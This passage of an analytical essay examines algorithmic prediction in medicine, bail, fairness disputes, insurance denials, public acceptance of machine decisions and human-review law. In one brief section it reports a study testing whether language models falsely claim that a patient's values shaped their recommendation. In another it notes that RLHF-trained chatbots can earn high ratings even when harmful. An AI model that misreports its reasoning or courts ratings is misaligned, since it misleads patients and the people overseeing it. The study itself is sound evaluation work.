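People also make mistakes about their own future satisfaction. Psychologists call predicting one's own feelings *affective forecasting*, and a well-known error is that healthy people tend to think life with a disability would be worse than disabled people say it is. They picture the loss and forget how much else in life continues. The models similarly exaggerate the effects of poor health, and they may have learned to do so from healthy people's writing.

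A predictor can therefore be right about what a man would have said but wrong about how he would feel. This problem is smaller for a permanent coma, in which he would have no later feelings to misjudge, but serious for conditions that people live with. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study in which most of the seriously ill patients rated incontinence, or needing care from others, as bad as death or worse. Some of them might have changed their minds after living that way for a year.

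*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* discusses a review which found that most patients' preferences about end-of-life care stay stable, but that around 30% change unpredictably. Neither a predictor that relies on old answers nor a relative who remembers an old conversation can follow those changes.

False beliefs about treatment cause a different kind of mistake. *The influence of the probability of survival on patients' preferences* reports that 11% of 287 older patients said they would want CPR if they had a chronic illness and less than a year to live. After they learned that at most 5% of such patients survive to leave hospital, only 5% still wanted it. Meier, Vilpert and colleagues (2023) found that older Swiss people who overestimated the chance of surviving CPR were more likely to want it (*Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Is Associated with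 Higher Preferences*).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a man counts surviving as +10 and dying during CPR instead of peacefully as −1. He should want CPR if his chance of survival, *p*, satisfies 10*p* > 1 − *p*, which means *p* is above about 9%. He believes his chance is 50%, so he says yes to CPR. His chance is actually 5%, and he would say no if he knew that. A predictor trained on answers like his will learn to predict yes, and the researchers will count that prediction as correct because it matches his answer.

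Meier's participants came from the same ageing survey that Starke's team used, so some of the answers the team's predictor learned from were probably based on this mistake. A better test would be to explain the real chances to people before asking what they want.

### What relatives have at stake

A wife who decides for her husband may lose him or spend years caring for him. *End-of-life care values and treatment preferences among Japanese breast cancer patients* compared 218 patients with their families and found that 51.5% of family members prioritized prolonging life, compared with 37.2% of patients. Patients were more likely to value staying independent (88.1% against 65.1%) and not being a burden (75.2% against 58.6%).

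Relatives generally try to follow the patient's wishes, but *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* concludes that they can't fully set aside their own. It adds that a wrong prediction doesn't always mean a surrogate has misunderstood the patient, because the two may feel differently about taking risks. Psychiatric News' *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (2026) similarly reports that in dementia, surrogates' own values and assumptions about life with the disease seem to affect what they recommend.

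Doctors have less at stake than relatives, but their predictions were less accurate. Doctors usually know the patient less well, and that seems to matter more than having less at stake.

A patient may also care how a decision affects a relative. If a woman's main wish is not to be a burden, her daughter can't work out what she would want without considering how much the daughter herself can bear. A predictor would need that information too.

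Relatives also have a reason to make sure the hospital does what the patient wanted. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study in which patients' stated preferences matched the orders in their medical records only 30.2% of the time. These patients had already said what they wanted, so a better predictor would not have helped them. Some critics of the P4 therefore argue that hospitals should spend the money on better advance directives instead.

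Surrogates can find deciding agonising, and Shalowitz and colleagues suspect that they reason less clearly at a real bedside than in an experiment. Earp and colleagues hope that a prediction would ease some of the surrogates' distress. The case for a predictor is clearest for patients without relatives, because its prediction might be the only evidence of what they want.

### Whether the prediction needs the patient's reasons

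Starke and his colleague Ralf Jox criticised the P4 before Starke's team built its own predictor. They argued that respecting a patient requires applying the reasoning behind his preferences, which takes a rich shared history with him. Earp and colleagues reply that a family can respect a grandfather's wish to refuse treatment if he falls into a coma without knowing why he holds it. They add that relatives' low accuracy in predicting patients' wishes suggests that a shared history seldom gives people this insight.

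The reply works when Grandpa has stated a wish that fits the situation, but less well when doctors face something he never considered. If he refused machines because he dreaded being helpless for years, he might accept a breathing tube for two days after an operation. Someone who knows only that he refused machines will get this wrong. Similarly, a program that stores a man's *w* without his reasons can't determine when to ask him again.

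*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* raises the objection from the other direction, and John's email shows why its title is plausible. If the family has the email, they can read it themselves. If John never wrote anything relevant, a model trained on his shopping and holiday plans has little evidence of what he would want. But a family can't quickly read 30 years of emails, so a program that found the right one would be useful even if nobody trusted its prediction.

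A P4 could draft an advance directive while the patient is still able to correct it, an idea Earp and colleagues credit to Ballantyne and Style. This would avoid much of the difficulty, because the patient would supply the missing reasons and a wrong guess would lead to a conversation instead of the wrong treatment.

### What a correct prediction proves

The crude rule for comas was as accurate as relatives without using any information about the individual, so 70 or 80% accuracy doesn't show that a system grasps what an outcome means to a particular person. That accuracy may reflect only what the outcome means to most people. Patients who disagree with the majority would provide better evidence. If a system correctly identified the quarter of people who would want treatment in a hopeless coma, without wrongly adding many others, it would have learned something about them as individuals.

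Even then, it could have found a correlation, perhaps with religion, that has nothing to do with a given patient's thinking. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) tests GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 by varying only what the patient says. Each model reads a medical case that ends either with no stated preference or with one of 12 statements, such as that quality of life matters more to the patient than length of life. The model then recommends a treatment, rates how aggressive it is from 1 to 5, and reports whether the patient's values influenced the recommendation. If a model reports that the values had an influence but recommends the same treatment to a patient who wants the opposite, its report is probably false.

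## Scoring systems already used on patients and defendants

Programs that predict what a patient would want are mostly prototypes, but hospitals, courts and insurers have long used simpler scoring systems to help decide who gets care or goes free. These systems turn recorded facts about a person, such as age, diagnoses or past arrests, into a number. Nobody claims they understand illness or prison, so their record shows how much a decision-maker can get right without understanding either.

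### Formulas against experts

In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared clinical prediction, where an expert considers the facts about a person and forms a judgement, with statistical prediction, where a fixed rule combines the facts, for example by adding up weighted test scores. Meehl found about 20 studies that had tried both, on questions such as which prisoners would break parole. The formulas did at least as well as the experts in nearly all of them.

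William Grove and colleagues (2000) combined 136 such studies in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate than the experts. The formulas were substantially better in 33 to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and the experts were substantially better in 6 to 16%. Even more experienced experts were less accurate than the formulas on average. Experts did relatively worse when the information included a clinical interview, which is surprising because an interview seems like their best chance to learn something a formula would miss.

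Formulas have some advantages over clinicians. They always give the same result for the same facts, and their weights can be based on the outcomes of thousands of earlier cases. Clinicians may give too much weight to one vivid detail, and often never learn whether their forecasts were right.

These results are strong evidence that accurate prediction doesn't require feelings or a stake in the outcome. But the studies scored only predictions that researchers could check, such as a diagnosis or a return to prison. Even a formula that forecasts survival more accurately than a surgeon doesn't estimate a patient's *w*.

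Meehl also described a case in which people should ignore the formula. Suppose it gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, and then his doctor mentions that the professor has just broken his leg. The 90% no longer applies, but the formula has no input for a broken leg. This exception has to stay narrow, because an expert who overrides the formula for every unusual detail will lose its advantage.

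### Bail decisions in New York

Soon after an arrest, an American judge often has to decide whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues trained an algorithm on New York City records to predict what defendants would do if judges released them. In one simulation, using its predictions reduced crime by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or reduced the number in jail by up to 41.9% with no more crime. "Crime" in these figures mainly means failing to appear in court, the risk that New York law told judges to consider. Violent crime also fell in the simulation, and the algorithm could achieve these gains while reducing racial disparities.

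The judges had seen the defendants in person and could be embarrassed if someone they released did harm. They still released almost half of the 1% of defendants the algorithm rated riskiest, and more than half of those released missed court.

Comparing an algorithm with judges is difficult because nobody knows what a jailed defendant would have done if released. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, explains that the data come from the decisions researchers hope to improve, which is known as the *selective labels problem*. The problem affects only cases where the algorithm would release a defendant whom the judge jailed. Researchers can check court records to see whether a defendant returned to court if the judge released him but the algorithm would have jailed him.

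Kleinberg and colleagues used this fact, together with the nearly random way in which the city's courts assigned cases to judges. With invented numbers, the comparison works like this:

1. A lenient judge and a strict judge each get 1,000 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 900, of whom 90 miss court. The strict judge releases 800, of whom 72 miss court.
2. The algorithm ranks the lenient judge's 900 by risk and sends the riskiest 100 to jail. Of those 100, 40 had missed court.
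3. That leaves 800 people free, of whom 50 missed court.

The algorithm released as many people as the strict judge, with 50 missed hearings instead of 72, and the researchers know what each of those people did.

This method can't test what would happen if the algorithm released people whom even lenient judges jail. The headline figures therefore depend on the assumption that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with similar records. If a judge jailed a defendant for threatening a witness in the courtroom, and nobody recorded the threat, the algorithm will look better than it is. The comparison between judges makes it likely that the improvement is real, but the exact percentages are less certain.

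The algorithm also leaves open how bad jail would be for the defendant. Let *p* be the chance that he misses court, *H* the harm if he does, and *D* the harm that jail would do to him. Releasing him does less harm on average when

*p* × *H* < *D*

Suppose two defendants have the same score, with *p* at 0.3 and *H* at 10, so the expected harm from releasing either one is 3. If the first has savings and no dependents, the harm of jailing him, *D*, might be 2, and the judge should jail him. If the second is a single father who would lose his job and his flat, *D* might be 5, and the judge should release him. Kleinberg and colleagues recognise that judges may care about more than the algorithm predicts, so they also looked at violent crime and race. But they couldn't check for considerations that the court's records leave out.

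A judge who seems to make bad forecasts might therefore just have unusual values, but a later study suggests that this doesn't explain everything. According to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*, the economist Ashesh Rambachan analysed 758,027 of the city's pretrial decisions and found that those of at least 32% of judges were inconsistent with maximising expected utility. Roughly, accurate forecasts and a consistent way of weighing the risks could not explain their choices. Better forecasts could help those judges whatever they value. However, a recommendation may also change what judges have at stake. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) finds signs that it reduces their liability for mistakes.

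### Choosing between kinds of mistake

Many American courts have used a commercial score called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* recounts a study in which Dressel and Farid asked 400 people online to make the same prediction, each from short descriptions of 50 real defendants. The participants were right 62% of the time and COMPAS 65%.

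But the participants had an unusual advantage, because they learned after each answer whether it was right. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* repeated the comparison and found that algorithms beat people on three other sets of data. The gap was especially large when people got no immediate feedback, and judges usually get none. Algorithms also did better than people when both had more detailed information about each defendant.

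The better-known dispute about COMPAS concerns which mistakes it makes. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018) describes two standards for a score. *Calibration* requires a given score to mean the same risk in every group. *Equalised odds* requires people with the same outcome to have the same chance of a high score, whatever their group. The news organisation ProPublica accused COMPAS of racial discrimination because it failed to meet equalised odds, and its maker replied that it was calibrated.

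An invented example shows how both could be right:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High score, reoffends | 35 | 14 |
| High score, doesn't reoffend | 15 | 6 |
| Low score, reoffends | 5 | 8 |
| Low score, doesn't reoffend | 45 | 72 |

The score is calibrated because, in both groups, 70% of people with a high score reoffend, and so do 10% of people with a low score. But among people who would not reoffend, 25% (15 out of 60) get a high score in group A, compared with 8% (6 out of 78) in group B.

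Loftus and colleagues cite two proofs that a score can't meet both standards except in special cases, such as when it makes no mistakes or when the groups reoffend at the same rate. Making the score more accurate won't remove the conflict unless it becomes perfect. Somebody has to decide how bad it is for an innocent person in group A to face a higher risk of jail, and how much accuracy is worth giving up to prevent it. The score contains no answer to these questions, so courts that adopt it without discussing them accept its makers' answers.

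### Cost in place of illness

American health systems run programmes that give people with complicated illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use a score to decide who gets them. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined a widely used commercial algorithm, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically selected patients with scores in the top 3%. It also asked doctors to consider the programme for any of their patients who scored above the 55th percentile.

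The score was supposed to identify patients with the greatest health needs, but its developers had trained it to predict how much each patient's care would cost in the following year. Cost was a natural proxy because sicker people usually cost more, insurers already record every payment, and one aim of the programme was to save money.

The score predicted cost well. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost an average of $35,541 and White patients $34,059. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia at the same scores.

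This happens because less money is spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. Obermeyer and colleagues point to several likely causes, including poorer people's difficulty reaching a doctor even when insured, discrimination, and Black patients' lower trust in the health system. The developers had kept race out of the algorithm's data, but an accurate forecast of cost would still reproduce the gap in spending.

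To estimate the effect on patients, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. They replaced healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the two groups at the cut-off were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those automatically selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The researchers then trained three new algorithms using the same kind of data and the same method, changing only what each one predicted. "Avoidable" costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

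| What the algorithm predicts | Share of all costs in its top 3% | Share of active chronic conditions in its top 3% | Black patients in its top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three predict all the outcomes reasonably well, but the share of Black patients in the top group nearly doubles from the first to the last. Somebody who checked only overall accuracy could easily think the choice between them hardly mattered.

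The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data from 3.7 million patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the manufacturer changed the target to a mixture of predicted health and predicted cost, this excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

The error was using predicted costs to decide which patients needed help. A machine with a deep understanding of illness would not have avoided it if its developers had given it the same target. A wise doctor who honestly predicted each patient's costs for the next year would have ranked the patients in much the same order.

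Doctors, who did understand illness, had a chance to correct for the score's wrong target, but their knowledge of the patients did little to make up for it. Of the patients the hospital enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and the difference could easily be chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have given 26.9%. Administrative rules also affected enrolment, so the doctors may not deserve all the blame.

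The new target is better, but it is still a proxy. Two patients with four chronic conditions each can be bothered by them to very different degrees. The hospital also assumed that the sickest patients would benefit most from the programme, which may not be true of someone whose illness no longer responds to treatment. Obermeyer and colleagues note that the same problem arises with defendants, because police software predicts recorded crime, and the police record more crime among groups they watch more closely.

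### A predicted discharge date

Many older Americans get their government health benefits through private insurers, in plans called Medicare Advantage. After a fall or an operation, these patients may need weeks in a rehabilitation centre or nursing home, and the insurer decides how long to pay. UnitedHealth, the largest seller of these plans, has used a program called nH Predict from its subsidiary naviHealth. The program compares a new patient with a database of about six million others and estimates how many days of care the person should need, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of the insurers.

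Gene Lokken was 91 when he fell at home and broke his leg and ankle. His doctor recommended physical therapy. The newsletter reports that UnitedHealth's insurance arm paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and that his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. In November 2023, his estate became the lead plaintiff in a lawsuit against the company.

The plaintiffs allege that the program's estimates are unrealistic given what patients need and that UnitedHealth limited how far its employees could depart from them (Wisconsin Law Journal, 2025). Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* adds that, according to the complaint, the company disciplined and fired employees who didn't follow the program. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* traces part of this to the health news site STAT, which reported that managers had set clinical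 staff a goal of keeping stays within 1% of the projected days. UnitedHealth says it uses the program only as a guide.

If the report about the 1% goal is right, the goal matters more than the quality of the forecast. For a patient projected to stay 20 days, 1% is less than five hours, so an estimate of how long similar people stayed would in effect limit how long this person may stay. If managers applied the goal to an average across many patients, a few could stay much longer, but only if others left early. The estimate might also be a proxy, like cost, if past patients went home when their insurers stopped paying rather than when they had recovered.

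The best-known allegation is that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. The figure is the share of challenged denials that ended in the patient's favour, but the complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Of 10,000 denials, that would mean 20 appeals, 18 of them successful. The error rate across all 10,000 could then be anywhere from 0.18%, if all the other denials were right, to 99.98%, if they were all wrong. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, but some with the strongest cases may be too ill to do so. The 90% figure is therefore almost no help in estimating how many of the unchallenged denials were wrong.

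The same difficulty affects the industry as a whole. The newsletter reports that Medicare Advantage insurers, whether or not they used algorithms, refused 3.2 million requests in 2023, that patients appealed about 12% of the refusals, and that more than 80% of those appeals succeeded. Insurers therefore reversed roughly one refusal in ten, but the share they should have reversed could be much higher.

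The court has so far ruled on narrower questions. On 13 February 2025, it dismissed several of the claims but allowed those for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith to continue (Becker's, *Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage AI denials to move forward*). At that stage, a judge decides whether the allegations would support a claim if they were true, not whether they are true. The remaining dispute is largely about whether UnitedHealth kept a promise in its plan documents. The documents said clinicians would make coverage decisions, and the plaintiffs allege that the use of nH Predict was inconsistent with this (Chipman and Graham, 2026, *AI in insurance coverage decisions*).

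In March 2026, the judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over internal records on whether it had designed the technology to override doctors' judgement, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*. In August, the two sides were arguing about whether the company could add a defence after the deadline, which the plaintiffs said in *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) had passed more than a year earlier. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota allowed the change on 1 September, and its *Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their expert evidence. In early October 2026, the case was still in preparation, and the court had not found that nH Predict was inaccurate or that it had replaced clinicians' decisions.

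### Who decided what mattered

People supplied the values in all these systems when they chose what to predict and what to do with the prediction. Obermeyer's team kept the data and method the same and changed only the prediction target, and most of the bias disappeared. That is good evidence that the main fault lay with the target rather than with the algorithm's lack of understanding.

Nobody has published a comparable test of nH Predict. Researchers could compare patients with the same projected discharge date in two offices, one where staff may override the projection and one where managers enforce it. If patients with complications stay longer only in the first office, the staff are adding a judgment of what matters to the patient, which the program lacks. If those patients go home on the projected day in both offices, letting staff override the projection isn't enough to add that judgment.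 The records that UnitedHealth must disclose may at least show how much freedom its staff had.

Even a well-chosen target suits only the kinds of case its designers had in mind. Suppose the program projects 16 days for a woman with a broken hip, partly because her husband can look after her at home, and he dies on the twelfth day. His death, like the professor's broken leg, makes the forecast useless, and a clerk with no special concern for her could see why. The program will keep the same date unless someone enters the change, because it can't check for changes itself. A language model that reads her notes might detect the change, although half the models in Kilov's study were worse than people at spotting such details.

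An appeal is supposed to catch such cases, but it depends on the patient knowing that she can appeal, having the strength to do it, and being able to manage until the answer comes. If she gives up and goes home, the insurer will record a stay of exactly the length the program predicted. The forecast will look correct and, as with Susan's breast operation, nobody will see a mistake to investigate.

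For the same reason, the ordinary records of a system in use can't show how often it fails people in ways its designers didn't expect. Obermeyer's team could detect the bias only because the hospital also had diagnoses and laboratory results, and most outside researchers can't get that kind of access to a commercial algorithm. The records also can't show whether a system that understood more would have done better, because no such system was deciding the same cases.

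An insurer or regulator could learn much more by reviewing a random sample of denials, including those nobody appealed. If independent clinicians checked 400 denials, they could estimate the share that were wrong to within about five percentage points. But they would see only what the files contain, so someone would also have to ask the patients what going home early had meant for them.

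## Public acceptance and human review

Most patients and defendants never choose the systems that score them. When researchers ask people who should make such decisions, most prefer a human, and lawmakers in several places have tried to require human involvement. But this preference may have little to do with how well machines decide, and human involvement may not improve the decisions.

### Objections to machines that decide

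*People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) reports nine online studies with participants from the United States and Canada. In the first six, each participant read about either a human or a machine in charge of a serious decision and rated how permissible this was from 1 to 5.

| Decision | Human | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | 4.33 | 2.80 |
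| Parole | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| Risky surgery on a child, who dies | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| Missile strike that misses a terrorist and kills four children | 2.97 | 1.69 |
| Missile strike, successes and failures combined | 3.53 | 1.90 |
| Risky surgery on a child, who recovers | 3.43 | 2.71 |

People gave higher ratings when a missile strike went well, but they still preferred the officer to the computer. So their objection isn't only that they expect a machine to choose badly.

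In the surgery cases, a car has hit a boy called Jason, who will probably be paralyzed for life. An operation could repair his spinal cord but has a 5% chance of killing him, and nobody can reach his parents. If the operation works whenever it doesn't kill him, it is the better choice as long as Jason would value a year with paralysis at less than 95% of a year without it. Neither the doctor nor the computer has any information about how he would compare the two. Participants may have assumed that the doctor would have a better idea, but nothing in the scenario suggests that he would.

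Bigman and Gray think people object partly because they don't believe machines have a complete mind. Participants rated how well each decider could think, for example by planning, and how much it could feel, for example pain or fear. The parole computer scored 2.73 out of 5 for thinking and 1.20 for feeling, while the human committee scored 3.88 and 3.70. When the researchers accounted for these ratings, the gap in permissibility shrank from 1.62 points to about 0.64 for parole, and no significant gap remained for the failed surgery.

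This calculation can't show which belief came first. Someone who dislikes the idea of a computer granting parole may rate its mind lower for that reason. Bigman and Gray also tried to change people's beliefs by giving the medical computer an expressive voice and having it describe its own emotions. Its rating for feeling rose only from 1.14 to 1.95, and its permissibility rating rose from 2.29 to 2.43, which could be chance. They suspect that a computer with apparent feelings also unnerves people. In the study where Jason recovers, beliefs about the decider's ability to think helped explain the gap, but beliefs about its ability to feel did not. The evidence that people want a decider with a fuller mind is therefore stronger than the evidence that they want one with feelings in particular.

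People are much more willing to let a machine advise. When 100 participants chose who should decide about Jason's operation, 64 picked the doctor with advice from the computer, 32 picked the doctor alone, and only 4 picked the computer. A better record helps too, if people notice it. Only 7% chose the computer over the doctor when both had a 75% success rate, but 72% did when the computer's rate was 95%. Other participants rated just one decider each, and for them the higher success rate made no significant difference. ("Success" meant a decision with a positive outcome, so the researchers had already settled what counted as good for the patient.)

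How people judge an AI's decision also depends on the question they are asked. In *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*, participants rated an AI's choice less moral than a person's, with average ratings of 53 and 62, but did not rate it less permissible or more wrong.

### The fear of being treated as average

In *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019) report that people were less willing to use health care from an automated provider than from a human, and would pay less for it. They attribute this to *uniqueness neglect*, the worry that a machine will overlook what is distinctive about a patient. People who considered themselves more unusual resisted more. The resistance disappeared when the researchers described the AI's care as personalised, when the care was for somebody else, or when the AI only supported a human's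 decision.

A patient with a *w* of 0.7 might fear that the machine will advise him as if he had the average *w*. The fear is sensible when a system learns from other people's data. It applies to doctors too, since they badly misjudged breast cancer patients' priorities.

Bonezzi suggested that providers could reduce the fear by making care seem more personalised, according to NYU's *Patients trust doctors over medical AI* (2019). A program could do this by mentioning a patient's grandchildren before giving him the same recommendation it gives everyone. He would then be more likely to accept the advice, even though it would be no better suited to him.

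If people object less when the care is for somebody else, that matters for policy because hospital managers and legislators mostly choose systems for other people. They may not feel objections they would have as patients.

Patients also weigh their dislike of a machine against its results. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, reanalysed Longoni's data and found that people clearly preferred the automated provider when they knew it had performed better. Longoni and Bonezzi (2020), in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute*, replied that they had never claimed people always reject medical AI. They see resistance as one consideration among several, including cost and performance, which would mean the two sides mostly agree.

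### High ratings for machine advice

People can also prefer a machine's moral judgement when they don't know where it came from. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, showed a representative sample of 299 American adults moral evaluations written by people and by GPT-4, without naming the source. They rated GPT-4's evaluations higher on almost every measure, including trustworthiness. Participants did better than chance when later asked to identify the source.

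*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Gray and colleagues, 2025) compared advice from GPT-4o with advice from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes an ethics column for the New York Times. Americans rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy and thoughtful than Appiah's. Gray also co-wrote the research on people's aversion to moral decisions by machines.

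The two sets of findings are compatible. Bigman and Gray's participants knew that the decider was a machine and judged whether it should have the power to decide. Aharoni's participants judged a piece of writing that had no consequences for anyone, and people can admire advice without wanting its author to make the decision.

Knowing the source of advice also affects trust. *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian and distrust utilitarian moral advisors* (Myers and Everett, 2025) found that people trusted an AI adviser less than a human one even when both gave the same advice. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* links trust to both the quality of the advice and whether people know its source.

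Acceptance also varies with the task. The Pew Research Center surveyed about 5,000 American adults for *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025). In the survey, 73% thought AI should play no role in advising people about their faith in God, while about two-thirds accepted at least a small role in developing new medicines.

These figures don't measure whether a machine deserves trust. In Liang's shopping experiment, immediate ratings were almost the same for a harmful chatbot as for a helpful one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains chatbots to earn high ratings, so high ratings partly reflect that training. Aharoni and colleagues worry that people may accept harmful moral guidance uncritically.

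Unpopularity is also poor evidence of how well a system decides. In Bigman and Gray's study, 28% of participants still chose the doctor over a computer that succeeded more often. A more informative test would be whether people trust a system more when it is right than when it is wrong. Human reviewers need to tell these cases apart because they decide which recommendations to overturn.

### Laws that require a person

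Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, that a law authorises, or that the person has explicitly agreed to. Where an organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must still let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

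EU data protection law restricts significant decisions based "solely" on automated processing. European regulators say this includes decisions where a bank clerk simply approves whatever a program recommends. They expect the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A program's projections might also count as automated decisions if a European insurer made its staff follow them closely, as UnitedHealth reportedly did with nH Predict.

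In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending Article 22 of the GDPR to let companies rely on the contract exception even when a human could have made the decision. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has already replaced the article in the UK version of the GDPR. The Act permits more automated decisions, subject to safeguards, and treats a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it. California's 2026 law on dismissals also singles out those that AI decides alone.

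Article 14 of the EU's AI Act sets out what reviewers of *high-risk* AI systems must be able to do. These systems include those that help decide who gets a job, a loan or public benefits. Their makers must design them so that reviewers can understand the systems' limits, interpret and override their output, and stop them. Reviewers must also be able to stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Another article requires organisations that use such systems to choose reviewers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

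Companies don't have to comply with Article 14 of the EU AI Act yet. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them in a law that entered into force on 27 July (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that the Act lists by use, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The new law didn't amend the GDPR.

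### What reviewers catch and what they spoil

These rules assume that a person who takes part in a decision can recognise the machine's mistakes. Ben Green (2022) challenged this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, a study of 41 such policies. He found that people mostly can't do what the policies expect. He also argued that the policies make faulty algorithms look safer and so help governments adopt them. He would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that its form of oversight works, before the public or its representatives approve the plan.

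Experiments support his doubts about reviewers. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to assess breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, whatever their experience. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right 20% of the time, and even the most experienced were right only 46% of the time.

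Warning reviewers about the problem may not be enough. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Doctors who received correct advice from a language model scored about 85% on six cases, while those whose advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases scored about 73%. The study had no group without AI, so it doesn't show how well the doctors would have done alone.

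Reviewers can also overturn correct recommendations. Suppose a program is right in a share *a* of cases, and a reviewer corrects a share *c* of its mistakes but spoils a share *f* of its right answers. She reduces the number of mistakes only if

(1 − *a*) × *c* > *a* × *f*

If a program is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, and a reviewer corrects 30% of its mistakes but spoils 5% of its right answers, she removes 30 mistakes and adds 45. To reduce the number of mistakes, the percentage of mistakes she corrects would have to be more than nine times the percentage of right answers she spoils. If the program were right 980 times, it would have to be more than 49 times as high. As a program improves, its reviewer needs to be better at telling its mistakes from its right answers to avoid adding more mistakes than she removes.

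The formula counts every mistake equally, so it undervalues some reviewers. A nurse who corrects very few projected discharge dates may still be worth having if one of them is the date for the woman whose husband has died.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people and AI together did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to beat the better of the two when that was the people, and to fall short of it when that was the AI. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%. In another, on identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. People who are good at a task may be better at judging when to follow the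 AI. If so, the law requires human review most often in the cases where the reviewer is least able to help, because organisations have the strongest reason to automate a decision when the AI does better than their staff.

The results of later medical trials vary. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors difficult cases. Doctors who could use GPT-4 scored 76%, and those with only conventional resources scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. The researchers wrote the instructions for GPT-4 when it worked alone, while the doctors had no special training in using it, so better training might have brought their scores closer to GPT-4's.

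A Swedish breast-screening trial, MASAI, had a better result. It assigned more than 100,000 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening in which AI sorted the scans by risk. One radiologist read most of the AI-sorted scans and two read the riskiest. The AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers than standard screening and reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%. The AI directed the radiologists' attention to the scans that most needed it, and they didn't simply approve its answers. Many reviewers under the GDPR or the AI Act will instead check a recommendation that is already on the screen.

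All these tasks have a right answer that doesn't depend on what anybody wants, so they show how well reviewers correct predictions but give little evidence about whether reviewers correct valuations. A human reviewer can feel sorry for a patient without knowing his *w*. If she reads the same file that the program uses, she may have no more information about *w* than it has. She can learn it by talking to him, but Article 14 doesn't require this, and the GDPR gives people a chance to express their view only in some cases and after the decision. People may still have a claim to a human decision-maker on grounds of dignity, even if she doesn't make the decision more accurate.

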